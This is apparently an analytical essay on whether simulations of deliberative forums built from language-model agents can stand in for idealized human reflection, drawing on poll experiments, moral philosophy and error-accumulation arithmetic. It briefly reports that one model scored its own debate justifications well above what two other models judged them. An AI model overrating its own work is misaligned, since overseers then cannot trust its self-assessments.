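To test how much weight agents give to one another, Jang and colleagues showed each Shin-Kori agent a statement opposing the position it had taken after reading the summaries. They kept the wording the same but presented the statement as the agent's own last speech, as an expert's view, as another participant's view, or with no source. The table shows the percentage of agents that ended on the side the statement supported.

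| Model | Agent itself | No source | Expert | Another participant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-sol | 93 | 75 | 34 | 18 |
| GPT-6-luna | 92 | 91 | 76 | 57 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 91 | 43 | 42 | 20 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 83 | 37 | 22 | 10 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 81 | 36 | 15 | 19 |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 85 | 42 | 16 | 11 |

The first column probably has little to do with persuasion. The prompt does not include the agent's earlier survey answer, so a speech under the agent's name is the best available evidence of which side its character supports, and an agent that answers to match the speech is staying in character.

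More surprisingly, crediting the argument to an expert made it less effective than giving no source in all six models, though the difference was only about one point in GPT-4.1-mini. Perhaps a model treats unattributed text as background fact and text attributed to another speaker as one opinion among several. Whatever the reason, a simulated forum puts a name on every speech, so its agents receive their peers' arguments in the form that moved opinions least in five of the six models.

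GPT-6-sol's 18 percent may overstate the influence of peers, because about as many of its answers changed in the policy experiment when agents simply retook the survey. This comparison is rough because the two figures come from different questions. Jang and colleagues do not report a version of the source test without any statement, which would show how many agents switch for no reason. GPT-6-luna's 57 percent is far above its likely noise, but a few sentences from a stranger would probably not change that many people's minds about a nuclear plant.

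Some models may therefore give their peers' opinions too much weight. The untrained twins in DEBATE seemed to do this, converging several times as much as people did. But agents can also converge because they all drift to the same default, and a measure of convergence alone can't distinguish this from persuasion.

### Transcripts that look like deliberation

Reading the simulated debates might make these doubts hard to believe, because the agents acknowledge earlier speakers and answer their points. Over three rounds, the number of distinct reasons each GPT-6-sol agent had given rose from an average of 2.3 to 4.1, and most agents gave reasons for both sides.

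Jang and colleagues scored these transcripts using parts of the Discourse Quality Index, which political scientists developed to rate debates. The index covers how well speakers justify their claims, whether they appeal to the common good, and how much respect they show others. The researchers added reciprocity, or whether a speech answers a specific earlier point. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did the scoring because GPT-6-sol had rated its own justifications much higher than those two models had (2.75 out of 3, compared with 1.95).

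The scores did not show whether opinions had changed in a room. In ordinary rooms, 47 percent of agents changed sides. In rooms where agents had received a reminder or made an opening argument, none did. The rooms without movement scored slightly higher on justification (1.98 compared with 1.94) and reciprocity (0.96 compared with 0.85 out of 1), and much higher on respect (1.95 compared with 1.25 out of 2). Only appeals to the common good were more frequent in the ordinary rooms. The sealed monologues, in which agents had nobody to debate with, also scored at least as high as the debates on every scale that applied to them.

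The scales are not very reliable. Two of the researchers independently rated 105 speeches. Their agreement, measured by weighted kappa (1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance), was 0.64 for respect but only 0.28 for reciprocity, 0.24 for the common good and 0.19 for justification. Better scoring might reveal differences that these scores miss. But a good speech shows only that the model can write good speeches, and to learn whether it affected anyone, the researcher has to remove it and survey the listeners again.

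### What moves opinion in a human forum

Weak peer influence in a simulation counts against it only if real participants influence each other more. People can also persuade themselves, and a participant who changes sides after a weekend of deliberation may have been persuaded by the briefing booklet or the experts. Two experiments with real deliberative polls separate some of these causes.

*Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects* (Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues, 2010) reports on a poll in and around New Haven, Connecticut, about expanding the local airport and sharing tax revenue between towns. The poll had 133 participants, according to a summary by the research centre J-PAL, *Disaggregating the Effects of Deliberation on Policy Attitudes in the United States*. Half the participants discussed revenue sharing before the airport, and the other half did the reverse. When they were surveyed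 between the two sessions, all of them had received the same invitation and briefing materials, but only half had discussed each subject.

Discussion changed opinions a lot on revenue sharing, which had received little public attention, and slightly on the airport, which residents had already argued about. In both halves of the group, the option that would have beaten every other in a one-to-one vote changed from state-encouraged to voluntary sharing during the period when that half discussed revenue sharing. J-PAL therefore attributes most of the change on this topic to the deliberations rather than to the briefing materials or casual conversation. The deliberations included a plenary session as well as small groups, so the result does not isolate what participants learned from one another.

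*Deliberative Democracy and the Resource Curse* (Sandefur, Birdsall and colleagues, 2020) tested the effect of information without discussion in Tanzania, which had recently discovered large reserves of natural gas. The researchers interviewed 2,001 adults. About 700 of them watched a balanced half-hour video on what to do with the gas, and roughly 400 of these viewers were also invited to two days of small-group discussion and questions to experts. Several weeks later, the researchers resurveyed 93 percent of the original sample by phone.

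The video alone raised scores on a quiz about the gas by 0.13 standard deviations but had no detectable effect on any of the five policy opinions. Among people invited to the event, quiz scores rose by 0.33 standard deviations, support for exporting gas rose by 0.27, and support for distributing the revenue as cash fell by 0.29. If people mainly learned from briefings and then made up their own minds, the video should have changed their opinions more. But the event was much longer and included experts, who also provide a kind of briefing.

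Sandefur and colleagues also tested for peer influence. They had randomly assigned participants to groups of about 15, so some groups happened to begin more favourable to a policy than others. The starting views of a person's group had no detectable effect on that person's final views, but the estimates are imprecise. If the rest of a group began one unit more favourable to exporting gas, the effect on a member could plausibly have been anything from −0.50 to +0.31 units.

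On this evidence, the Korean simulations may resemble human groups in one respect, since the starting mix of opinions often made little difference in either. But the Tanzanian test was much milder, because random groups of 15 differ only modestly in their starting opinions, and none is likely to have begun unanimous and ended unanimous on the other side. The test would also not detect any benefit of discussion that every group shared, such as having to explain one's reasons aloud.

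Goyal and colleagues found a link between the statements made in a room and its members' final views, which suggests stronger peer influence. But nobody assigned the statements at random, so this is weaker evidence of causation than an experiment that varied them would provide. *When Deliberation Produces Persuasion rather than Polarization* (Esterling, Fung and Lee, 2019) proposes a statistical method for measuring persuasion within small groups and applies it to a large randomized experiment. Estimates of this kind could serve as a human benchmark for simulations.

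Neither the Connecticut nor the Tanzanian experiment included a human version of the sealed monologue, in which people would read the briefing and write several statements alone before answering again. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether a peer effect of 0.32 agents in a room of six is too small. Even if people persuade themselves as much as the agents do, a simulation would still have to bring its agents to the right conclusion, and none of the six models did so in the Shin-Kori replay.

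## Whether an idealized deliberator should match real people

All of these tests treat any difference from the real forum as an error in the simulation. This standard is right for forecasting a panel's vote but more questionable for studying idealized reflection, because the panel had limited time and information. At the end of their weekend in Dallas, the delegates to America in One Room still answered four in ten factual questions incorrectly. If simulated delegates who knew every answer had reached different opinions, the difference might count in their favour.

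*AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) describes two demands on any picture of public opinion. The mirror criterion is that people must be able to recognize themselves in it, and the reflective criterion is that they should first have weighed their aims against other people's conflicting values. A weekend forum can partly meet both, but people might not recognize themselves in the conclusions of a simulation that had run for centuries.

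### What the ideal improves

How much a forum can reveal about idealized reflection depends on what is idealized. In some accounts it is the thinker, and in others it is the method or the conversation.

Roderick Firth's *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1952) proposes that an act is right if an ideal observer would approve of it. According to a summary from the Swiss university EPFL, this observer knows and can vividly imagine every non-moral fact, has no personal stake, is dispassionate and consistent, and is otherwise normal. Firth leaves out moral facts because the definition would be circular if the observer already had to know what was right. A forum's briefing gives participants a little of the observer's knowledge, but organizers deliberately recruit people with different stakes. Participants also talk to each other, while the observer has nobody to talk to.

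Peter Railton's *Moral Realism* (1986) is about what is good for a particular person. In his example, a traveller named Lonnie feels ill and craves milk, unaware that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him feel worse. A fully informed Lonnie who made no errors of reasoning would advise the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids, given his actual condition. A participant in a deliberative poll who learns a surprising fact and changes an answer has taken a very small step toward being fully informed. But the final survey asks for the participant's own opinion, not for advice to someone who missed the weekend. After ten thousand simulated rounds, an agent's opinion could differ greatly from its advice, because what it had come to want might suit only someone who had also been through those rounds.

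In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls idealizes a method in which people start with the judgments they make when they are calm, confident and have nothing to gain, and look for principles that would explain them. Where a principle and a judgment conflict, they revise one or the other until the principles and judgments fit together, a state he calls reflective equilibrium. In the most demanding version, they would also consider every plausible alternative and the arguments for it, which Rawls doubted anyone could do. The first steps can happen in a real forum. At least one in eight members of the Shin-Kori panel wanted both to finish the reactors and to reduce nuclear power. To reach reflective equilibrium, they would have to find a principle that supports both answers, such as not wasting what the country has already built, or give one up, but they could complete the survey without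 doing either.

Jürgen Habermas idealizes the conversation. In *Moral Consciousness and Communicative Action* (1983), he holds that a norm is valid only if everyone it affects could agree to it in a discussion that anyone may join, where anyone may question any claim and nobody is coerced. Real forums resemble this ideal more than the others, although they include only a sample of those affected and many do not seek agreement. But his account also counts against simulation. He insists on actual discussion, so a program that correctly predicted everyone's agreement would still not have obtained it. One of his reasons is that people who speak for themselves can stop others from misdescribing their interests.

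*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposes that a powerful AI should act on the wishes people would share if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished to be, and had developed further together. In its simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is box A, but in Yudkowsky's terms his volition is box B. In a harder case, Fred hates Steve and has persuaded himself that killing Steve would protect others. Yudkowsky does not count the killing as part of Fred's volition if Fred sincerely wants to be free of hatred and, once free of it, would be horrified by the plan.

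Forums partly meet two of these conditions, since participants learn facts and develop their views together. Yudkowsky also wants to model people's interactions because nobody grows up in isolation. But no deliberative poll tries to turn its participants into the people they wish they were. A later description, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, sets even more demanding conditions, including perfect self-knowledge and all of the AI's knowledge.

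Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, tries to specify such a goal precisely. Indirect normativity, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term, means describing a process that would work out what to value instead of listing the values. As the blog post *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* explains, Christiano's proposal starts with a mathematical model of one human brain and an environment for it. The simulated person has powerful resources and vast time to think, and the AI adopts the values the person finally chooses. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* puts a similar idea as a formula, in which w is a possible world and U its value:

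U(w) = how good I would judge w to be after an idealized process of reflection.

Christiano considers his proposal the first precise goal that isn't obviously terrible, but not an adequate way to control AI. It resembles the sealed monologue more than a forum because it starts from one person. A match with a forum could help show that the brain model behaves like a human in ordinary conditions, but it would not show that a vast amount of time would improve the model's judgment.

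### The match-or-improve dilemma

There is a six-step argument against treating a simulation's agreement with real forums as evidence that it is a good guide to idealized reflection.

1. A real forum's conclusion depends partly on its members' ignorance, fatigue and deference to one another.
2. A simulation that must reproduce the conclusion must therefore reproduce the effects of those limits.
3. Idealized reflection excludes those limits, so this simulation does not represent it.
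4. A simulation that may depart from the forum can do so because it has removed a limit or because it has misrepresented the people.
5. The departure alone does not reveal which of these happened.
6. Agreement with the forum therefore does not show that a simulation idealizes well, and disagreement does not show that it idealizes badly.

The first step matters more in some forums than in others. Organizers can reduce social pressure, as they did in Dallas, and the Tanzanian experiment showed no clear sign of peer influence. Where social pressure and similar limits barely affect the result, an idealized panel has little to correct. If its result still differs greatly from the real forum's, the difference is probably an error unless the simulation has some other advantage.

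The fifth step holds only for someone who knows nothing about the simulation except its result. The agents in the Shin-Kori replay had far less information and discussion than the panel, and no obvious advantage that could have improved their judgment. A defender of the replay would therefore have little reason to think that they judged better than the panel.

Agreement between a simulation and a forum is also ambiguous. If a misconception raised support in the forum by 10 points, a simulation that corrects it but has a bias that adds 10 points will match the forum's result exactly. Hewitt and colleagues face a similar difficulty with chatbots, since they allow that a chatbot's influence on people might be better than a poll's.

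### A flood barrier and a wrong figure

A hypothetical case shows what else a researcher would need to know. A town convenes 200 residents to decide whether to build a flood barrier. The briefing puts the cost at 40 million euros, but it omits maintenance, which brings the true cost to 90 million. The real panel approves the barrier with 62 percent in favor. Two simulated panels use the true cost, and each rejects the barrier with 41 percent in favor. The researcher then reruns both simulations with the mistaken briefing.

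| Support for the barrier | Real panel | Simulation X | Simulation Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Briefing says 40 million | 62% | 60% | 43% |
| Briefing says 90 million | not known | 41% | 41% |

Simulation Y rejects the barrier at both prices, so correcting the cost figure explains almost none of its disagreement with the panel. Its agents may be drifting towards an answer the model usually gives, as many did in the Korean experiments. Simulation X accepts the barrier at the low price, matching the panel under the panel's own conditions. Correcting the figure lowers support by 19 points, and the simulation then rejects the barrier.

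Even X may be wrong about the residents. They might value their homes at 90 million and still have voted for the barrier. X would then have drawn the wrong conclusion from the right facts, and its rejection of the barrier would be no improvement from the residents' point of view.

The town could find out by reconvening the panel, giving the true figure to a random half, surveying everyone, and then telling the other half. With 100 people in each half, the margin of error on the difference would be about 14 points. The town could therefore distinguish a fall of 19 points from no change, but not from a fall of 10.

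The correction is a clear improvement because the cost is a matter of fact. Like Fred, the residents wanted protection at a reasonable price, and the wrong figure misled them about how to get it.

### Matching first, then improving one thing at a time

The example suggests a reply to the dilemma. A simulation should match real people under the conditions they actually had, and differ from them only when the researcher changes a stated condition. Let F(c) be the share of real people who would support a policy under condition c, and S(c) the share of agents who do. The first test is whether S(c₀) is close to F(c₀), where c₀ is the forum as it happened. The next is whether a change to c₁, such as a corrected briefing, has the same effect on both:

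S(c₁) − S(c₀) ≈ F(c₁) − F(c₀).

This removes much of the apparent conflict, because the simulation must be able to reproduce ignorance and fatigue when it represents ignorant and tired people, but need not include them in every run. So far, though, the reply is mainly an ambition, since none of the models in the two poll replays reliably passed the first test.

Improvements may also interact. Suppose 60 percent of agents support a policy in the ordinary forum, 58 percent with a fuller briefing, 59 percent with an extra day, and 42 percent with both, because a long briefing has little effect on people with no time to read it. The interaction is

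S(both) − S(briefing) − S(day) + S(neither) = 42 − 58 − 59 + 60 = −15 points.

Someone who tested the changes separately and added the results would expect a fall of 3 points instead of 18. Five possible improvements give 32 combinations, and real panels could test only a few of them.

Philosophers of science have a related dispute about simplified models, though they use "idealization" to mean a deliberate distortion, such as ignoring friction, rather than an improvement. A simulated forum can be idealized in both senses, for example by giving participants unlimited time and leaving out coffee breaks. Rice (2018), in *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality*, rejects attempts to justify such distortions as harmless and separable from the rest of a model. If a simulated forum's distortions are inseparable in this way, adding time could also change how it misrepresents people.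 Luo and Chua (2026), in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization*, are more hopeful, arguing that scientists can justify inferences from a model without fully reversing its idealizations. A partial programme of human tests could therefore still provide evidence, but it would not show that every untested combination works.

Someone also has to decide which changes to a deliberator are improvements, and making it match real people first does not settle that question. Firth's observer would be dispassionate, for example, but a person who lives beside a nuclear reactor might reasonably reply that fear is the appropriate response to the risk.

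### Checking the reasoning

A researcher could instead ignore the verdict and check how the agents reached it. In the flood case, the researcher could confirm that the briefing left out maintenance, that the new total is correct, and that pumps would protect the same streets for less. If every step is sound, the real panel's different conclusion shouldn't matter.

This works well for facts and arithmetic, but the written steps may not have influenced the verdict. Jang and colleagues found that they could not tell from the quality of their agents' debates whether anyone had changed sides. So the auditor would also have to alter a step, for example by restoring the cheaper figure, and see whether the agents still rejected the barrier. Simulation Y would fail this test even if its transcript contained a flawless discussion of maintenance costs.

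Most policy arguments also include a value judgment that no document can confirm, such as whether safer streets are worth another 50 million euros. Careful people can disagree about this. The auditor can establish that the agents understood the choice, but not that they weighed it as the residents would.

### Asking the participants

A researcher could show residents on the real panel the agents' reasons for rejecting the barrier and ask whether they accept them. This gives a say to the people whose views the simulation is supposed to represent, and could reveal that the simulation has missed something obvious to anyone who lives by the river.

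How well real people can check an idealized deliberator's conclusions depends on what Yudkowsky calls distance. At short distance, a person would readily agree with the extrapolated wish once someone explained it. At medium distance, they would agree only after long education and argument, and at long distance they would find the conclusion incomprehensible. A change of view that follows from a corrected cost is at short distance, so an afternoon with the panel might be enough to check it. If the conclusion came from centuries of simulated thought, the participants might have no useful way to judge the reasons for it.

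Participants may also endorse an argument only because it is well written. In the study by Hewitt and colleagues, about 44 percent of people who discussed a policy with a model said it had changed their views. The researcher should therefore commission an equally polished case for the barrier and show it to a random half of the panel. If 70 percent endorse the reasons against the barrier and 66 percent endorse the reasons for it, the endorsements are weak evidence of which conclusion the residents would reach.

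Asking people only after the agents have made their case has a further problem. Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods but reliably turns altruists into egoists. Its readers approve of the change afterwards, while an altruist who has not read it may regard it as brainwashing. Asking people beforehand which changes they would count as improvements would make it harder for a process to win approval by changing the people who judge it. But it would also give a great deal of authority to their present views about reflection, which could also be mistaken.

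### The authority of a fully informed self

Even if a simulation passed all these tests and could tell people exactly what they would want if they knew everything, it's not clear that they should follow its advice. David Sobel gives two reasons for doubt in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994). To compare possible lives, the informed self would need to know what each is like to live. But experiences affect one another, so someone who has known every luxury can't experience a modest life as a person who has known nothing else does. The informed self might also regard ordinary human life as we would regard life after a severe brain injury, and give advice that the actual person has good reason to resist.

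Connie Rosati, in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), argues that what people can appreciate depends on their personality. To appreciate every possible life, someone might need traits that no single person could combine. If acquiring those traits changed the person completely, it is unclear why the original person should accept the changed person's judgment about what is good for them.

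One answer is to idealize the deliberators less. The flood panel needs to know about costs, water levels and the people whose homes might flood, but not what it is like to be a monk. Carlsmith says he would trust a version of himself that had unlimited time and patience and could observe any part of the world, but was not much more intelligent than he is. He trusts the imagined self less as it becomes harder to understand. This answer suits local policy better than questions about how humanity should live in the distant future, where simulation is supposed to be most useful.

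David Enoch's *Why Idealize?* (2005) argues that many supporters of idealized reflection can't use the ordinary reason for preferring ideal conditions, which is that they make judgments more accurate. For example, we prefer the judgment of someone with a good watch because it is more likely to match the actual time. If there are independent truths about value, idealization could similarly make people better at finding them. But these supporters deny that such truths exist and say that the reflection itself determines what is valuable, so they can't say that ideal conditions help people find them.

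Sobel later replied that information gives people a more accurate idea of the thing they want, which matters even if wanting it is what makes it good. Fred's diamond and the flood barrier fit this reply well. Carlsmith accepts that avoiding such mistakes is a good reason to idealize, but thinks it covers only the easy cases. People also have conflicting desires and wish they were free of some of them, and no fact about the world determines which should win. The philosopher Dale Dorsey argues that both sides have overlooked how many purposes idealization can serve in a theory of what is good for someone. Idealization can also serve different purposes in a simulation, where correcting a false belief would need different evidence from resolving a conflict of values.

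### More than one idealized answer

The idealized answer may also depend on arbitrary details. Carlsmith points out that people who read the same books in different orders might end up with different values. There is also no obvious place to stop improving the process. If ten copies of a person think for a thousand years, and another ten check each step, one could always use a hundred copies or add another layer of checking.

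He considers three ways to choose the right process and finds problems with all of them. The facts alone don't determine how much weight to give simplicity or intuition. A person's present views about how to reflect may conflict with each other. Asking what they would choose after idealized reflection is circular, because the answer depends on which process of reflection they go through first. For example, someone who had been brainwashed might endorse the brainwashing.

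Different processes might still agree on many things. Carlsmith doubts that many of his plausible idealized selves would devote themselves to eating bricks, even if they disagreed about much else. Validation could therefore look for conclusions that survive reasonable changes to the process. Suppose a researcher reverses the order of the witnesses, uses different models, and has the agents think alone or in groups. Across these runs, support for the barrier ranges from 38 to 57 percent, but support for doing nothing never exceeds 8 percent. The researcher could then be fairly confident that the simulated deliberators reject doing nothing, but not whether they favor the barrier.

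Agreement among the models is worth little if it comes from a shared bias, and all six models in the Shin-Kori replay agreed on the wrong outcome. The researcher would first need to show that the simulations match how real people respond under conditions they can experience, including when a panel hears the witnesses in a different order.

Yudkowsky would also require stronger grounds for a recommendation than for a warning. Suppose our distant future selves would probably place a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand. He thinks this would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes. When the extrapolation becomes too uncertain, he wants the AI to stop or ask its programmers instead of guessing.

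Revel and Pénigaud are similarly cautious, drawing on democratic theory. They argue that no collective will exists independently of the procedure used to express it, and that computed summaries of opinion should help people examine their views but not bind them. In the flood case, if a simulation rejected the barrier, even a well-tested one, that would be a reason to check the cost and ask the residents again, but not to overrule them.

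## From agreement over days to reflection without a time limit

Suppose a future simulation passes the tests that current ones fail. It predicts how a panel will vote after a weekend of deliberation, and its agents change their minds for the same reasons people do. A researcher then runs it for ten thousand rounds and presents the result as what those people would conclude after ample reflection. That inference needs five premises:

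1. The simulation matches real forums, which last hours, days or months.
2. The questions in those forums resemble the ones that the long run is meant to answer.
3. Whatever produced the match keeps working in the same way as deliberation gets longer.
4. Small errors stay small over many rounds.
5. If people really deliberated for that long, they would come closer to their idealized judgment.

Someone who gives each of the five premises an 80 percent chance of being true, independently of the others, should give all five only a 33 percent chance. The premise that simulations match real forums does not hold yet. All six models in the Shin-Kori replay ended on the wrong side, and none of the five that Wali and Tayyab tested matched the delegates in Dallas. Later models may do better, and the argument would then depend on the other four premises.

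### Unfamiliar questions and longer transcripts

Forums have considered questions such as whether to finish two reactors or admit fewer refugees. Participants know the options, experts can write a briefing, and the models were trained on years of public argument about the subject. Someone who wants to simulate centuries of reflection may ask a very different question, such as what people today owe to those who will live ten thousand years from now. Hardly anyone has a settled opinion about this, and no briefing could supply the missing facts.

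People also respond differently to unfamiliar subjects. In the New Haven poll, discussion moved opinion much more on revenue sharing, which few residents had thought about, than on the airport. If a simulation's errors grew as topics became more obscure, that would be a good reason to distrust it on questions nobody has debated.

Deliberation may also change in character as it goes on. In the Korean policy debates, Jang and colleagues' two judges scored the justifications of GPT-6-sol's agents at 2.10 out of 3 in the first round, 1.93 in the second and 1.82 in the third. Over the same rounds, the score for answering other speakers' points rose from 0.70 to 0.94 out of 1. These scores are not very reliable, and nobody knows how they would change in later rounds. It would be unreasonable to extend the decline in justification scores in a straight line, since it would reach zero at about round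 sixteen.

In a very long run, the designer would probably also have to drop or summarize earlier speeches, which a short run can keep in full. Ten thousand rounds with six speakers produce 60,000 speeches, or three million words at 50 words each, which is likely too much to put in every prompt. Losing speeches could matter a lot, because many of the Korean agents that had argued for a side abandoned it once they could no longer see their own speeches. A summary that left those speeches out might cause opinions to start changing again, and a three-round test would not reveal this.

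### How small errors add up

Suppose 57 percent of a panel supports a policy before deliberating. Under one possible rule, each round moves support half the remaining distance to 61 percent. Under another, each round adds 2 points.

| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway to 61 | 57 | 59 | 60 | 60.5 | 60.9 | 61 |
| Add 2 points | 57 | 59 | 61 | 63 | 67 | 97 |

If people follow the halfway rule and the simulation adds 2 points each round, their results match after one round, differ by 1 point after two, and differ by 36 points after twenty. A poll would need about 9,200 participants to have a margin of error of 1 point, and the average deliberative poll has 226.

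Under some conditions, though, a small error in each round does guarantee a small error at the end. Let f(x) be the support that one round of human deliberation produces when it starts from x, and g(x) the support that one simulated round produces. Assume that from any starting point the simulation misses by at most b points in a single round:

|g(x) − f(x)| ≤ b.

Assume also that human deliberation shrinks differences by a factor r:

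|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ r|x − y|.

If r is 0.5, two panels that start 10 points apart are at most 5 points apart after a round. The simulation's total error e(t) after t rounds then obeys

e(t + 1) ≤ b + r·e(t),

because each round adds up to b points of new error and shrinks the old error by the factor r. If the simulation starts with the right opinions, repeating this step gives

e(t) ≤ b(1 + r + r² + … + rᵗ⁻¹) = b(1 − rᵗ)/(1 − r).

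When r is below 1, the total can never exceed b/(1 − r). The table gives the largest possible error, in percentage points, when b is 1.

| Rounds | r = 0.5 | r = 0.95 | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 2.9 | 3 |
| 20 | 2.0 | 12.8 | 20 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 19.9 | 100 |
| No limit | 2.0 | 20.0 | no bound |

The columns are nearly the same after three rounds, but after a hundred the simulated percentage is either almost right or possibly off by the largest possible amount.

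These are worst cases, in which every error is in the same direction. If the errors were random and independent, with a typical size of one point, they would partly cancel, and the typical error after a hundred rounds would be 10 points for r = 1 and about 3 for r = 0.95. But the worst case is more relevant, because a model that leans slightly towards one side of a question probably leans that way in every round.

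The bound depends on how strongly *people's* deliberation shrinks differences. This is much easier to measure in the agents, where the shrinkage can be very strong. For example, GPT-6-sol's rooms mostly ended close together wherever they had started. Yet on five of the seven Korean policy questions, the public's actual view lay outside the range of those endpoints.

A slow process can hide this problem for a long time. Suppose support for the policy starts at 57 percent among both the people and the agents. In each round, the people move 5 percent of the remaining distance towards 61 percent, while the agents move 5 percent of the remaining distance towards the model's default of 41. After three rounds, support is 57.6 percent among the people and 54.7 among the agents, a gap that one ordinary poll could easily miss. Given enough rounds, a clear majority of the people supports the policy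 and a clear majority of the agents opposes it. The agents' opinions are stable by then, which might make the result look more trustworthy.

### After the weekend

Nobody has observed a deliberation that lasted decades, but a few researchers have followed up with participants in short forums. For *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (2024), Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues resurveyed the America in One Room delegates in July 2020, ten months after they met in Dallas. They combined each person's answers to the 26 most polarized questions into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). The last column is calculated from the averages.

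| | Before | End of weekend | Ten months later | Share of change remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 4.34 | 3.17 | 4.01 | 28% |
| Environment | 4.04 | 3.91 | 4.12 | none |
| Economy | 4.26 | 4.79 | 4.34 | 15% |
| Health | 4.03 | 3.79 | 3.81 | 92% |
| Foreign policy | 3.87 | 2.87 | 3.71 | 16% |
| All 26 questions | 4.14 | 3.87 | 4.05 | 33% |

Two thirds of the overall change had disappeared, and the rest appears to vanish when compared with the control group. The weekend had also brought the average Democrat and the average Republican significantly closer on 20 of the 26 questions. Delegates on both sides moved toward the middle and later drifted back, so their differences stopped shrinking once the deliberation ended.

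Other effects lasted or appeared later. Fishkin and colleagues found that participants preferred Joe Biden to Donald Trump by 28.2 points in October 2020, compared with 3.8 points in the control group. Participants were no better at naming the party that controlled each house of Congress when they left Dallas, but they were better ten months later. They were also following the campaign more closely than the control group, which may be how they learned it. A simulation could have matched the participants perfectly on the Sunday they went home and still have missed both effects.

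Online deliberation about climate policy had a similarly indirect effect. *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* (2025) describes an experiment with 962 participants, whom the organizers surveyed again a year later, before the 2022 congressional elections. Participants who considered climate more important were more likely to want a Democratic Congress, while the control group showed hardly any such link. The importance people gave to crime, which the participants had not discussed, was related to their vote in the same way in both groups.

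An earlier poll in and around the Hungarian town of Kaposvár had even less stable results. *Temporary and Lasting Effects of a Deliberative Event* (Lengyel, Göncz and Vépy-Schlemmer 2015) compares 90 people who deliberated for a weekend in June 2008 with 96 who had shown interest but did not attend. The share of participants who thought the government had a duty to provide jobs for everyone fell from 38 to 17 percent over the weekend, but was 43 percent in August 2009. Support for paying benefits to everyone in need rose from 53 to 80 percent, then fell to 59 percent. On both questions, the control group's views were much the same in 2009 as before the event. Support for a larger government role, even at the cost of higher taxes, kept growing, from 28 to 34 to 42 percent, though the financial crisis that hit Hungary between the last two surveys may have contributed.

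Changes in opinion lasted better over three months in a later American poll on election rules. *America in One Room: Democratic Reform Follow Up Study*, an unsigned draft, reports that support for restoring the vote to people released from prison rose from 50 to 65 percent and was still 58 percent at the follow-up. Support for random ballot audits rose from 57 to 64 percent and stayed there. The draft has a placeholder where the link to the control-group analysis should be, so these figures need some caution.

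Follow-ups show what happens when people stop deliberating, which is different from deliberating for longer. Fishkin and colleagues argue that a poll is still useful as a form of consultation if people return to their earlier views, because the poll's purpose is to learn what they think while the arguments are fresh. Afterward, memories fade, and people go back to their usual friends and news. Idealized reflection excludes forgetting, so the answers from July 2020 are not obviously a better guide to it than those from Dallas. But the weekend was also unusual, and some changes may have faded because people thought again at home.

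This leaves a researcher without a clear target. Suppose a simulation of the Kaposvár poll runs for the equivalent of a year. A final result of 17 percent saying that the government must provide jobs would match the participants' answers just after they deliberated, while 43 percent would match their answers a year later. The human data don't show which figure is closer to what the participants would think after a year of careful reflection.

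### Forums that last for months

Citizens' assemblies are better evidence on this point, because their members keep deliberating. Boulianne, Loptson and Kahane (2018), in *Citizen Panels and Opinion Polls*, studied a panel in Edmonton, Canada, that spent 42 hours over six Saturdays on energy and climate policy. Opinions changed in two of five policy areas, and both changes persisted six months later. Earlier studies, mostly of forums lasting a weekend or less, had found little evidence of lasting change. Longer deliberation might produce more durable opinions, but the panel also wrote a report for the city council, which may have contributed to the result, and only 55 people stayed to the end.

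Climate Assembly UK has a longer record. Its 108 members met over six weekends in 2020 to consider how Britain should reach net zero emissions. Elstub, Carrick and Allan, in *After Climate Assembly UK*, report how many members were "very concerned" about climate change at nine points, including these:

| | Very concerned |
|---|---|
| Start of weekend 1 | 46% |
| End of weekend 2 | 52% |
| Start of weekend 3 | 42% |
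| End of the assembly | 56% |
| April 2021 | 72% |
| September 2022 | 74% |

Up to the start of the third weekend, the assembly seemed to be making people slightly less concerned, but the largest increase in concern came after it had finished. In national polls, the figure barely changed over a similar period, from 52 percent in July 2019 to 54 percent in July 2022.

Part of that later increase may come from who answered the survey. The percentages correspond to 53 of 94 people at the end of the assembly and 54 of 75 in April 2021, so the number of very concerned respondents hardly changed while the number of others fell by about half. Elstub and colleagues report that the later respondents had begun the assembly about as concerned as everyone else, which makes a real change more likely. But members whose concern had grown may have been keener to fill in another survey. By contrast, members'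 belief that they had a say in what Parliament does rose during the assembly and then fell almost to where it began.

Averages also hide very different individual paths. The Scottish Government's *Scotland's Climate Assembly* describes one member, Rayne, who arrived knowing little and learned most over the first three weekends. Another member, Cliff, ended by saying that there was no climate emergency. An accurate simulation of an assembly would have to produce some members who, like Cliff, stay unconvinced for months.

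Even the longest forums are short compared with idealized reflection. In British Columbia, 160 citizens met about every other weekend for a year to review the voting system, according to Participedia. A year is roughly 180 times as long as a weekend, and a thousand years of reflection would be a thousand times longer than that.

### Moral history and models with a cutoff date

History might provide evidence over longer periods. The British Parliament voted in 1833 to end slavery in most of the empire, almost half a century after the organized campaign against the slave trade began. It might be possible to test whether a simulation of Britons in the 1780s reaches the same conclusion.

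The change in British opinion on slavery between the 1780s and 1833 would be a poor test of simulated long-term reflection. Most of the adults of the 1780s had died by 1833, so much of the change came from new people rather than from further reflection. Enslaved people also rebelled, economic interests shifted, and a reform in 1832 changed who could vote. No survey recorded what the public thought at either date. Choosing abolition as the example also assumes that reflection leads to the view we now hold, which is part of what the simulation would have to show. Any modern model would also have been trained on text that describes the outcome.

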